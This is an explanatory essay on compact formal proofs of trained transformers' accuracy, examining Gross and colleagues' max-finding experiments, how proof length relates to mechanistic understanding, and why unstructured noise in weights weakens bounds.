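# Whether shortening proofs about neural networks forces human-legible understanding

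## What a proof about a trained network is, and what understanding can mean

A compact proof of a neural network's performance is a mathematical proof that a particular trained network performs at least at a stated level on a task, and checking it takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) constructed such proofs for small networks that pick out the largest of several numbers. They reported that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of how the networks work, and that unstructured noise in the weights made it hard to find proofs that were both short and strong. If the finding holds in general, anyone who shortens such a proof has to learn something about the network. It remains open whether they must learn something a person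 could put into words, or whether a bare mathematical regularity is enough.

The proofs grew out of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers use the numbers inside a trained network to work out which algorithm it carries out. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The field has no settled way to grade the result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and notes that it has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Jason Gross, the lead author of the 2024 paper, told Daniel Filan (2025) in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP that his project began as an attempt to prove things about networks. He said it shifted to grading explanations of networks because proofs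 about large ones are so hard to get.

### The network and its parts

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the constants in those operations, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are fragments of words in a language model, and the whole numbers from 0 to 63 in the main experiment of Gross and colleagues. The transformer returns a number, called a logit, for each token that could be the answer. The token with the highest logit is the network's output.

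Gross and colleagues chose one of the simplest transformers possible, with one layer and one attention head. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (here a list of 32 numbers), and the network adds a second vector for the token's position. The attention head then copies information from all positions to the last one, more from some than from others. An unembedding table turns the resulting vector at the last position into logits. Language models have many layers of attention, alternating with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a nonlinear function at each position. The transformer Gross and colleagues chose is attention-only, meaning it has no MLPs.

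Elhage and colleagues showed that the arithmetic of a one-layer attention-only transformer expands into a sum of separate paths from input to output:

logits = sum over positions of (attention weight × contribution of the token there) + direct path

Three components fill in this formula, and with a vocabulary of 64 each is, in essence, a table of 64 rows and 64 columns. (Position in the sequence adds some smaller tables.)

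- The QK circuit, named after the head's query and key matrices, decides which tokens to attend to. It holds a score for each pair of a last token and a token elsewhere in the sequence. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one.
- The OV circuit, named after the output and value matrices, decides what an attended token contributes to each logit.
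- The direct path is the effect of the last token on the logits without any detour through the attention head.

### The theorem

All the theorems have one form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the trained network with its weights fixed, t is an input sequence, l is the correct answer for t, f is a rule for scoring the network's output against l, and E is the average over some distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and weight every possible sequence equally. The left-hand side is then the network's accuracy over all inputs, and a theorem with b = 0.9 guarantees that the network answers at least 90 percent of them correctly.

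Most earlier work on the formal verification of neural networks tried to prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the output. Learning theory has bounds on overall performance, but these usually hold for whatever network a training procedure tends to produce. The theorem above is about one set of weights and covers the whole range of inputs.

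A random sample of inputs gives a good estimate of average accuracy with very little work, so nobody needs a proof for that alone. Gross told Filan that a proof is still useful because it covers the rare inputs that a sample misses, and because it sets a target for automated interpretability that a powerful search process cannot meet by cheating, for example by attaching plausible labels to neurons. Filan objected that average accuracy is a poor measure if the worry is a rare disaster. Gross replied that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately, so the same method can give the dangerous cases more weight, though the resulting bound may be much worse.

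### The two parts of a proof

A proof consists of a computation, C, and a general argument, Q. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q establishes that this number is never too high, whatever the weights:

for every network M′ of the same design, C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ]

Running C on the weights of M gives the bound b, and the complete proof is Q together with a step-by-step record of that run. Gross told Filan that in practice C is a program in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and Q is an argument on paper that one could also write in a proof assistant.

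Q covers all weights, so a mistaken interpretation cannot lead to a false theorem. Suppose a researcher believes that the columns of the QK table are nearly identical and designs C to exploit this. C can return a number close to the network's real accuracy if the belief is true of that network. Otherwise, C still returns a valid lower bound, but it will be low, perhaps zero. The researcher uses insight into the network to choose C, and the size of b shows how well that choice fits the weights.

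The published proofs have a gap because Q assumes exact real arithmetic, while C runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they leave this to future work.

### Length and tightness

Any reasonable Q is much shorter than the list of the network's weights, so nearly all of a proof's length is the record of running C. Gross and colleagues therefore approximate the length by the amount of computation in the run. They report how fast this amount grows with the size of the vocabulary, the network and the input, and estimate the number of floating-point operations. The approximation works only in proof systems where the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. Some systems allow short proofs that take long to check, and for those one would count the checking steps instead.

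A proof's length does not include the time it takes to find the proof. Writing down 89 × 97 is enough to show that 8,633 is not prime, because a single multiplication confirms it, however long the search for the factors took. Gross and colleagues apply this rule to singular value decomposition, a standard procedure for splitting a matrix into separate directions of variation, ordered from strongest to weakest. They count only the work of confirming that the pieces are of the right kind and multiply back to the original matrix. The same rule excludes the months a researcher spends studying a network and the training of any auxiliary model whose output goes into the proof. A short proof may therefore contain numbers found by an automated search, and a checker can confirm them without anybody knowing why they work.

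The other measure of a proof is its tightness, the bound divided by the network's true accuracy. If a network is right 90 percent of the time and a proof guarantees 45 percent, the tightness is 0.5. A bound near zero is vacuous. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods against a list of explanatory virtues, equates tightness with an explanation's accuracy and shortness with its simplicity, and notes that the two trade off against each other.

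### What the proof compresses

Gross describes shortening proofs as compression, by which he means compressing the computation over all inputs rather than the network's description. His example for Filan was a network that finds the maximum without error. The shortest summary of its behaviour, "it computes the maximum", compresses the network very well but doesn't help a checker, who still has to establish that these particular weights compute the maximum.

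The two kinds of compression can even conflict. Replacing a network with a much wider one in which only a few units are active on any given input adds weights, so the network takes longer to write down. But it may also reduce the work per input, and so shorten the record of that work.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) grades explanations by description length, which Gross avoids. It acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human beings poorly. A description of a few lines can take an enormous amount of calculation to expand. Proof length does count calculation, but it measures the effort of a machine checking arithmetic, which may have little to do with a person's effort to follow the reasoning.

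### From no work to all the work

Proofs range from the null proof to the brute-force proof. The null proof gives the bound b = 0, which holds for every network because accuracy cannot be below zero, so nobody has to look at the weights. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, so the bound equals the true accuracy. With 64 tokens and sequences of four, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, inputs to run, and each further position multiplies the number by 64.

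A straight line joins the two. Suppose a checker runs the network on a quarter of all inputs, chosen from those the network gets right, and counts the rest as wrong. This proves an accuracy of at least 25 percent. (The work of choosing the inputs isn't counted.) Half the inputs give 50 percent, and so on up to the true accuracy. This requires no knowledge of how the network works, so Gross uses the line as his baseline for a proof without understanding. To improve on it, an interpretation has to yield a better bound for the same work, or the same bound for less work.

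To beat the line, a proof has to settle many inputs with one calculation. It puts inputs into groups, drops details that should not matter within a group, and shows that the network gets even the worst case in each group right. Handling the dropped details requires a technique called pessimal ablation.

Ablation is a common test in interpretability. A researcher replaces the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out, for example with zeros or average values, and checks whether the network still performs well. Pessimal ablation instead uses the values that hurt performance most. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer's logit at least 5 above every other, and the unexplained part can move any logit up or down by at most 2. At worst, the unexplained part takes 2 from the right answer and adds 2 to a rival. The lead shrinks to 1, so the answer is right whatever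 the unexplained part does. If the limit is 3 instead of 2, the worst case reverses the lead, and the proof has to count the input as wrong even if the network gets it right. Small weights without any known pattern can therefore lower the accuracy that a proof guarantees.

Gross and colleagues use what they call relaxations, because working out the worst case for each input separately would save no work. They replace a large group of inputs with a few simplified ones, which need not be genuine inputs, and prove that a bound for those few also holds for the whole group.

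Ordinary ablation tests have a flaw that measuring proof length avoids. Gross raised it with Filan when discussing causal scrubbing, a test that randomises whatever an explanation treats as unimportant. If the explanation is "the whole network", there is nothing to randomise and the score is perfect. A proof based on the same explanation has to use brute force, so it is long.

### Two senses of understanding

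*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up on which Gross is a corresponding author, states the position behind this work: a good mechanistic understanding of a network should allow one to write a proof of its performance, and the better the understanding, the shorter the proof. Gross also makes a separate claim, the converse, that a short proof requires understanding. He told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete", a play on the computer science terms for problems at least as hard as every other problem in their class.

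Whether the converse is true depends on what understanding means. Some philosophers, including Wilkenfeld (2019) in *Understanding as Compression*, tie it directly to compression. Others stress a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, and *Compressing Graphs* tries to combine the two ideas. If understanding is just compression, the converse is close to true by definition, so one could test it only after separating the two meanings.

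Structural understanding is knowledge of a regularity in the network that reduces the number of cases a proof must check, such as an independence, a symmetry or a low-rank matrix (one with few separate directions of variation). Nameable understanding is the ability to say in human concepts what a part of the network represents or does.

Suppose a proof must show that every entry in a table with 64 rows and 64 columns is below 10. If nothing else is known about the table, a checker has to examine all 4,096 entries. If each row is known to repeat a single number, the checker needs to examine only one entry per row, or 64 in total. This number stays the same if the row labels are shuffled, and it does not depend on whether the rows stand for whole numbers, French verbs or something no one has a word for.

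A name may still help somebody find a regularity. A researcher who knows that the rows stand for numbers might guess that the entries rise with the size of the number, so only the last row matters. But the proof uses the rising order of the entries, and it would work equally well if an automated search had found that order and nobody had connected it with size.

Someone still has to establish the independence, however. The obvious way is to read all 4,096 entries in the table and confirm that each row is constant, which saves the checker no work. The regularity reduces the work only under further conditions.

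One is that the proof uses the table many times. If it has to consider every combination of row, column and a third token, there are 64³, or 262,144, cases. If the column doesn't matter, there are only 4,096, and reading the table once takes little work compared with checking the cases it eliminates.

Another is that the regularity is visible in the weights before anyone computes the table. In a transformer, these tables are products of thinner matrices. Suppose the table is the product of a 64 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 64 matrix. Multiplying them directly takes 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 multiplications. If all 64 columns of the second matrix are identical, the columns of the product are identical too, and the proof needs to compute only one of them. Comparing the columns of the second matrix takes about 2,000 steps, and computing one column of the product takes 2,048 multiplications. Together,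 that is roughly a thirtieth of the steps in the direct calculation.

The columns of a trained matrix will be nearly identical at best, so the proof needs a limit on how far they differ and on how much harm the differences could do. Most of the work goes into establishing these limits. Gross told Filan that in the proofs for finding a maximum and for group multiplication, a later case, essentially all of the length went into error terms of this kind. Calculating what an idealised version of the network would do took up very little of the proof compared with showing that the actual weights come close enough to it.

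## How the study measured understanding, and what the measurements show

To test whether shorter proofs involve more understanding, Gross and colleagues had to measure the understanding in a proof as well as its length. They measured understanding by unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the network has the structure the proof relies on. They treat a proof that leaves fewer free parameters as involving more understanding.

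### Counting the free parameters

To measure a proof's unexplained dimensionality, the study first divides its steps into white boxes and black boxes. In a white box, the proof uses a stated regularity, for example that the QK table has only one important direction of variation. In a black box, the checker does a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, and accepts the resulting numbers. Each black box is a function from a finite set of inputs to a list of real numbers, so its number of free parameters is the number of inputs multiplied by the length of the list. A function that gives two numbers for each of 64 tokens has 128 free parameters. The unexplained dimensionality is the total number of free parameters in all the proof's black boxes.

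The brute-force proof for a network that finds the largest of four numbers has a single black box, the network itself. The network has 64⁴ possible inputs and returns 64 logits for each, so the black box has 64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰ free parameters, or about 1.07 billion.

The cubic proof, whose work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, separates the network into its paths. This leaves five tables as black boxes:

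- attention scores between the last token and every other token (64 × 64 = 4,096 entries)
- attention scores between the last token and each position (64 × 4 = 256)
- the contribution of each attended token to each logit (64 × 64 = 4,096)
- the contribution of each position to each logit (4 × 64 = 256)
- the direct path from the last token to each logit (64 × 64 = 4,096)

Together they have 12,800 entries, which Gross and colleagues round to the nearest power of two and report as 2¹⁴. Sequence length hardly affects the count once a proof separates the paths. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the same sum gives 14,848, which still rounds to 2¹⁴, while the brute-force count rises to 2¹²⁶.

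The four-number network has 8,320 weights, fewer than either count. The weights determine everything the network does, but a proof gets credit only for the structure it uses. The cubic proof treats each table as if its entries could be anything, although the large tables are all products of thinner matrices.

Unexplained dimensionality measures structural understanding, because its calculation does not refer to any human concept. Even a perfect correlation between this measure and proof length could not show that shortening a proof requires anyone to name what the parts of a network represent.

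The measure also does not test a proof's assumptions. The null proof contains no black boxes, so its count is zero. Only its bound reveals that the proof explains nothing.

### Length against unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues plotted proof length against the number of free parameters and found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer of them, a correlation they call suggestive. The table gives some of their results for four numbers, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over 151 networks.

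| Proof | Operations | Free parameters | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, cruder error limit | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.0003% |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic QK | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

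All the proofs shorter than the cubic one avoid checking every combination of three tokens. The low-rank proofs also approximate a table with one or two directions of variation and bound the error. The quadratic proof does the same for the QK table without multiplying out the matrices that produce it.

The correlation comes almost entirely from the gaps between three groups. From brute force to the cubic proof, the number of operations falls by a factof about four million and the count by a factor of about 65,000. From the cubic proof to the sub-cubic proof, the operations fall sixteenfold and the count roughly halves. Further down the table, both quantities stay within a factor of two, while the guaranteed accuracy ranges from 70 percent to almost nothing. The proof that approximates both QK and the direct path even has a higher count than the one that approximates QK alone, though this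 may be due to rounding.

Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions. A checker has to compute every entry of a black box, which takes at least one operation per entry. A proof with a billion free parameters therefore needs at least about a billion operations for any network.

The reverse does not follow from the definition. The cubic proof has only 12,800 free parameters but needs about 33 million operations, because it combines the entries of its tables in very many ways. The sub-cubic proof avoids most of that work by grouping all tokens well below the maximum and assuming the worst case for them. This is safe because the network assigns them little attention, which is a real insight into the network that unexplained dimensionality hardly reflects.

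According to the paper's list of contributions, Lawrence Chan developed the measure to clarify the paper's takeaway. The measure works better as an illustration of that takeaway than as an independent test of it.

### Faithfulness and tightness

Gross and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a second set of measurements, which applied the same proof strategy to 151 networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Running the same program on each network takes the same number of operations, so proof length cannot explain any difference in the bounds.

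The strategies in this comparison use a rank-one approximation of the QK table, which keeps its single strongest direction of variation. To measure how faithful the approximation is to a given network, Gross and colleagues divided the strength of the strongest direction by that of the next strongest. These strengths are called singular values, and their ratio averaged about 620. Networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds. For a strategy labelled "svd", the best-fitting line was

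tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that differences in the ratio account for 41 percent of the variation in tightness. The slope is shallow. The ratio had a standard deviation of about 130 across networks, and an increase of that size goes with a gain in tightness of only 0.026.

Gross and colleagues single out "svd" because it has the clearest upward trend, so its R² of 0.41 is higher than is typical of the strategies as a group. At other sizes, the R² for "svd" was 0.37 for five numbers, 0.23 for ten and 0.22 for twenty. It was 0.42 for ten numbers with a vocabulary of 128.

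For the "svd" strategy, some of the link again follows from the arithmetic. The strategy allows for an error of √2 times the largest singular value left over after the approximation, which is roughly the second singular value of the table. In an average network that value is about 13, so the allowance is about 18.5, or 3.3 after the scaling in the attention formula. Attention scores rise by about 1.24 with each step up in the size of a number. In the worst case, the error cancels the attention lead of the maximum over a number one or two below it, but not over a number three below. A larger second singular value increases the allowance, so the proof covers fewer inputs. The measurements show how large the effect is in real networks, and by this account it is modest.

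Within a class of proofs, more faithful understanding goes with better bounds, but across classes, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds, as the table shows. Gross and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when one combines the groups.

However, "understanding" means different things in the two comparisons. Within a class, it means how well one assumption fits a particular network, while across classes it means how much structure the proof assumes. A proof can assume more structure and still guarantee less, because every assumption is only approximately true and the proof has to allow for the error.

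Gross and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker bounds. One is that compression loses information unless the network is perfectly compressible, however well researchers understand it. The other is that weak bounds reflect gaps in the researchers' understanding. The difference matters if proofs are used to grade understanding, because under the first explanation a low score may be the best anyone could achieve for that network. The measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody knows the tightest bound possible for a proof of a given length.

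Even the weaker bounds are far better than a proof without understanding could achieve. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95 percent, while using the same number of operations to run the network on individual inputs would guarantee an accuracy of about one in four million.

### Whether short proofs require understanding

Gross and colleagues state their claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the published paper, they "find" that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding; an earlier workshop version used "show" instead. A heading in the paper drops "seem". The conclusion is more cautious and reports preliminary evidence that understanding can make proofs more compact. Slides from an October 2024 talk, on the website of the Topos Institute (2024), a mathematical research institute, also make the weaker claim that understanding "can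 help" to recover tightness.

The experiments give good support to the weaker claim, that understanding a network helps people write shorter proofs about it. Researchers who understood the network wrote proofs that were vastly shorter than brute force and still gave useful bounds. The stronger claim, that short, tight proofs require understanding, also covers proofs that nobody wrote. To support it, researchers would have to search for such proofs without first studying the network, and fail to find them. The study's only proofs written without understanding are the brute-force proof and the baseline of running the network on some of the inputs.

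The evidence is narrower than the number of proofs suggests. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, but 100 of them belong to one family, which combines ten ways of bounding the leftover error in attention, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice of whether to use one averaging trick. All 100 rest on the same interpretation, that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues first worked this out on a single network. The 151 networks turned out to work in much the same way, so the results show whether the proofs still work when the random seed changes, but give little evidence about whether shortening proofs about a different algorithm would also require understanding.

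Gross's description of his method to Filan somewhat strengthens the case for "require". He first set a limit on the proof's length, such as the square of the vocabulary size, and then looked for whatever would capture as much of the network's variation as possible within that limit. The limit therefore led him to look for structure. But he had already studied the network, and he often needed to know only a little about its structure. For the first step down from brute force, he said, it is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, without knowing that the token is the largest.

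In an appendix, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs depend little on an account of what the network does. Most of the insight has the form "the network varies more along this axis than along that one". They observe "using mechanistic insight or otherwise" that most of the matrices are close to rank one, and a standard decomposition finds the strongest direction automatically. A person looking at the result would notice that attention depends very little on the last token and rises steadily with the size of the other tokens. Gross and colleagues comment that "the proof complexity doesn't demand this level of analysis, yet", and that one therefore can't expect an automated search for short proofs to supply it. They come close to conceding that a short proof doesn't require understanding that people can put into words, although "yet" leaves open that tighter limits on length might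 require it.

Their best evidence for "require" comes from failure. The parts of the proof they could not shorten seemed to be parts they did not understand, and the main example is the OV circuit, where they had to multiply out the matrices in full. (The sentence that makes this point in the paper has "do have a mechanistic understanding" of this circuit. The argument only makes sense with "do not have", and the conclusion lists the OV circuit among the parts they could not significantly compact.)

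The OV circuit copies the token that the head attends to. For all but the smallest numbers, the largest entry in a row of its table belongs to the token itself, and on average it exceeds the other entries by about 22. The researchers could therefore name what the circuit does, but this understanding did not shorten this part of the proof. They lacked a structural account of how the weights copy 64 different tokens through a space of only 32 dimensions.

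The failure may have another cause. Gross and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a trick they used on the other tables does not obviously work for the OV circuit, and that a more sophisticated geometric algorithm seems necessary. If so, the problem may be a gap in their mathematical methods, which someone could fill without learning anything new about this network.

For the QK circuit, difficulty in shortening the proof goes with a lack of understanding almost by definition. Gross and colleagues say they do not understand how to combine the circuit's matrices into a good bound without multiplying them out, which is the same as saying they cannot shorten that part of the proof. Evidence that shorter proofs require understanding would have to identify the gap in understanding by some means other than the failed proof. Gross told Filan that whenever he has since got stuck on shortening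 a proof, including in later work on modular addition, he has found on inspection that he had not understood something he thought he had.

### Whether short proofs provide understanding

Gross and colleagues base the claim that short proofs provide understanding on a procedure in which they ran many proof strategies on the same network, found which gave the tightest bounds, and worked out what must be true of the weights for those strategies to do well.

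The direct path is the study's simplest example. One strategy replaces every row of its table with the average row and puts a limit on how far the rows differ from that average. This has little effect on the bound, so the rows must be nearly alike, and the direct path contributes much the same to the logits whatever the last token is. Similarly, if a strategy that first subtracts the average does better than one that doesn't, the token embeddings probably share a strong component.

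These inferences draw on several proofs, and a single proof would not have been enough. Nearly all of a proof is a record of about two million arithmetic operations, and nobody would learn much from reading it. Gross allowed for this when he told Filan that one might learn from a compact proof through "some automated process that translates from the compact proof back to intuition", but the study did not include such a process.

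The researchers could also get the same facts more easily. Gross and colleagues saw from vertical bands in a coloured plot of the direct-path table that the direct path's effect hardly depends on the last token. The plot also showed that the direct path slightly favours larger numbers, which makes sense because larger numbers are more often the maximum. Comparing the bounds revealed only that the table's rows are alike. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. On this evidence, short proofs can confirm what researchers know about a network and locate its regularities, but it is not yet clear whether they can lead to new insights.

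### Comparison with causal scrubbing

The case for measuring understanding by proof length also depends on how other measures perform. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the explanation "the whole network", but unexplained dimensionality gives it 2³⁰ free parameters, the worst result in the table.

Gross told Filan that counting the components in an explanation would not fix the problem, because an explanation could have a single component that runs the entire network. Counting components would also tie explanations to the way the network divides its computation, even though another division might be easier to understand.

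He still wanted to keep causal scrubbing, though. He suggested grading explanations on two scales, faithfulness and depth, with causal scrubbing as a good measure of the first and proof length of the second. He would judge depth by how the work grows. With brute force, it grows roughly as the number of inputs times the number of weights, while a very good explanation would reduce this to their sum. He thought a version of compact proofs that established only probable conclusions would look a lot like causal scrubbing.

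The two approaches can still give very different results for the same interpretation. Gross said he thought that replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one approximation improves the network's performance, so an ordinary replacement test would reveal no problem. Gross and colleagues' sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2 percent without this approximation. With it, the guarantee falls to 67.5 percent if the proof bounds the error fairly carefully, and to 31.6 percent if it avoids multiplying out the matrices.

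Gross told Filan that interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the behaviour a network has and little on the behaviour it lacks. He compared this to explaining how a person grows. Describing the processes of growth would be enough for most purposes, but a proof would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison.

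## Why unstructured noise makes proofs longer or weaker

Gross told Filan that some of the poisons in his comparison kill in tiny doses, so it isn't enough to know that a body contains very little of them. Small weights in a neural network raise the same problem. Many seem to do nothing, but anyone proving a bound on the network's accuracy has to show that they do no harm in combination. Gross and colleagues call such weights structureless noise when they can find no pattern in them.

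### The leftovers of the attention table

The clearest example of the problem is the QK table of the network that finds a maximum. This table is the product of four smaller matrices: the embedding of the last token (64 × 32), the query matrix (32 × 32), the key matrix (32 × 32) and the embedding of the other tokens (32 × 64). The network does not store the table itself. The product is very close to rank one, since its strongest direction of variation is hundreds of times stronger than the next.

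To avoid computing the whole table, a proof can approximate each of the four factors separately. It splits each embedding into two strong directions and a remainder, and each of the query and key matrices into one strong direction and a remainder. Multiplying out these sums gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain at least one strong direction, so they are rank one and take little computation. The last term is the product of the four remainders, and its entries look like random samples from a normal distribution.

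When Gross and colleagues multiplied out this last term for the network they examined most closely, they found it changes the difference between two tokens' attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7 (before the scaling in the attention formula), so the noise, at most about a quarter of that, is normally too small to make the network attend to the wrong number. But a proof can use this bound only if the checker does the multiplication that the approximation was meant to avoid. In the slides for a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross wrote "How???" beside the 1.85 figure and a picture of the four matrices.

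### Typical and worst-case errors

A simpler example shows why the size of the factors says so little about the size of their product. Take four 64 by 64 matrices in which every entry is either 0.01 or −0.01, with the signs chosen at random. Each entry of their product is a sum of 64³ = 262,144 terms, and each term is the product of four entries, so it is either 10⁻⁸ or −10⁻⁸. Most of the terms cancel out. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, while the worst case grows with the number itself:

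typical size: √262,144 × 10⁻⁸ = 512 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

worst case: 262,144 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻³

The worst case is 512 times the typical size. It occurs when all the entries are positive, and a checker who knows only that no entry exceeds 0.01 in size cannot rule this out. Each additional factor of the same kind multiplies the ratio by √64 = 8, so with ten factors the worst case is more than 130 million times the typical size.

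Knowing more about each factor narrows the gap. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and for a random matrix of this kind it is about 0.16. No entry of the product can therefore exceed 0.16⁴, or about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is a quarter of the previous limit but still 128 times the typical size. Getting the exact answer requires multiplying out the matrices, which takes 786,432 multiplications, compared with 16,384 steps to read every entry of the four factors.

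Gross and colleagues tried several ways of finding an upper limit on the error in the real network. In the table of their results, v is the vocabulary size (64) and d is the length of the network's internal vectors (32). The last column divides each limit by 7 to convert it into steps in the size of a number.

| Method | Work grows as | Limit on the error | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four factors | v²d | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
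| Multiply out three factors, use row differences for the fourth | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each factor | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences throughout | vd | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each factor | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes very little computation, but it only limits the error to 2,732. The scores of the smallest and largest numbers differ by about 440, so an error that large could reverse the network's ranking of any two numbers.

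The method of row differences uses the fact that attention depends only on how the scores in a row differ from one another. For a product of two matrices A and B, the difference between entries i and j of row r is

Σₖ Aᵣₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ) ≤ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × (largest difference within row k of B)

This works well if the entries within each row of B are nearly equal. They are in this network, because any two tokens differ little in each of the 32 coordinates of their embeddings once the strongest directions are removed. That regularity lowers the limit to 5.67 without anyone needing to know what the coordinates represent. But the formula replaces the entries of A with their absolute values, which discards the signs that make errors cancel. The resulting limit is three times the exact error when the formula is applied once, and about fifty times when it is applied to the whole chain of factors.

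### Multiplying out or accepting a weaker bound

The larger error limits directly weaken the guarantees. Gross and colleagues report three proofs about the same network. All three approximate the direct path, and they differ only in how they handle the QK table. The proof that multiplies out the table guarantees 67.7 percent accuracy. The proof with an error limit of 5.67 guarantees 63.5 percent, and the one with a limit of 97 guarantees 29.3 percent.

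The last figure is roughly what one would expect. If errors can cancel a lead of 14 steps, the proof can cover only sequences in which the largest number is further ahead than that. It is at least 15 ahead of every smaller number in about 37 percent of all sequences, and the proof needs some additional lead to allow for its other approximations. (In the main text of the paper, Gross and colleagues say that approximating every factor leads to a "trivial bound". That fits the Frobenius norms but not the 29 percent in their appendix.)

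A proof designer can multiply out the factors, which gives the exact error but makes the proof longer. Alternatively, the designer can keep the proof short by assuming that the errors combine in the worst way the checker cannot rule out, but this weakens the bound and may make it vacuous. A known regularity in how the four remainders fit together could remove this tradeoff, but Gross and colleagues did not find one.

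In a network this small, the choice makes little difference to the total length, because the proof has to multiply out the OV circuit anyway and v²d is only twice vd². It would matter in a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and internal vectors of 1,000 numbers, where v²d is 50 times vd² and 50,000 times vd.

Filan asked Gross what was wrong with multiplying out the matrices, since even for a large network this takes little compute compared with running every input. Gross agreed that matrix multiplication alone isn't that bad, but said the difficulty comes from nonlinearities between the matrices.

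Without nonlinearities, a checker can multiply two matrices once and use the result for every input x, because A(Bx) = (AB)x. An MLP puts a nonlinear function between the matrices, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula becomes A · ReLU(Bx), and which numbers become zero depends on x. For any one pattern of zeros, the layer still acts as a single matrix, but a layer with 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Most of them may never occur, but the checker has to look at the inputs to find out which do. Filan suggested that this amounts to running the network on every input, and Gross agreed. In a network with MLPs, the longer proof can therefore turn into the brute-force proof.

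Adding layers also makes the short proof worse, because each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it. The Topos Institute slides list this exponential growth in error with the number of layers as an open problem separate from the noise.

One way to limit the growth is to prove something narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism observed on a single input and certifies bounds on attention for all inputs in a small neighbourhood of that input, where errors have less room to grow. It does this for pretrained transformers far larger than the networks of Gross and colleagues. However, a guarantee of average accuracy would have to cover the whole range of inputs with such neighbourhoods, which could take almost as many neighbourhoods as there are inputs.

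### Noise without a short explanation

The four remainders may look like noise only because nobody has found the regularity in them. Gross and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the remainders' entries with random numbers of the same typical size. In 100 trials, the largest error averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The actual error of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders are not completely random.

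The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data, where a large maximum is more likely to be well above the next largest number, so noise does less harm. A person can state this regularity and even explain it, but it doesn't help with the proof, because it explains why the noise is larger than chance would make it, while the proof requires a reason why the noise is small.

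The theorem is about one particular set of matrices, so even if the remainders were completely random, a checker would have to make sure that the network's weights are not one of the rare draws in which the errors add up. Most people would accept "the signs are random, so the errors mostly cancel" as an explanation, but it only describes what usually happens with random matrices.

Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-interpretable description of why random errors do not compound across the layers of a network. They point to results by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) on error correction in randomly initialised networks. If they are right, no amount of research on such a network would find an explanation that a person could follow and that yields a short, tight proof.

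Most random matrices have no short description. The four matrices in the example above contain 16,384 random signs, and fewer than one in a thousand of the possible arrangements can be compressed by more than ten bits. However, this does not rule out a short proof that the product of the matrices is small, because a proof only has to bound the effect of the noise, not describe it. Singular values give one such bound without describing any individual entry, and better mathematical methods might give a tighter one.

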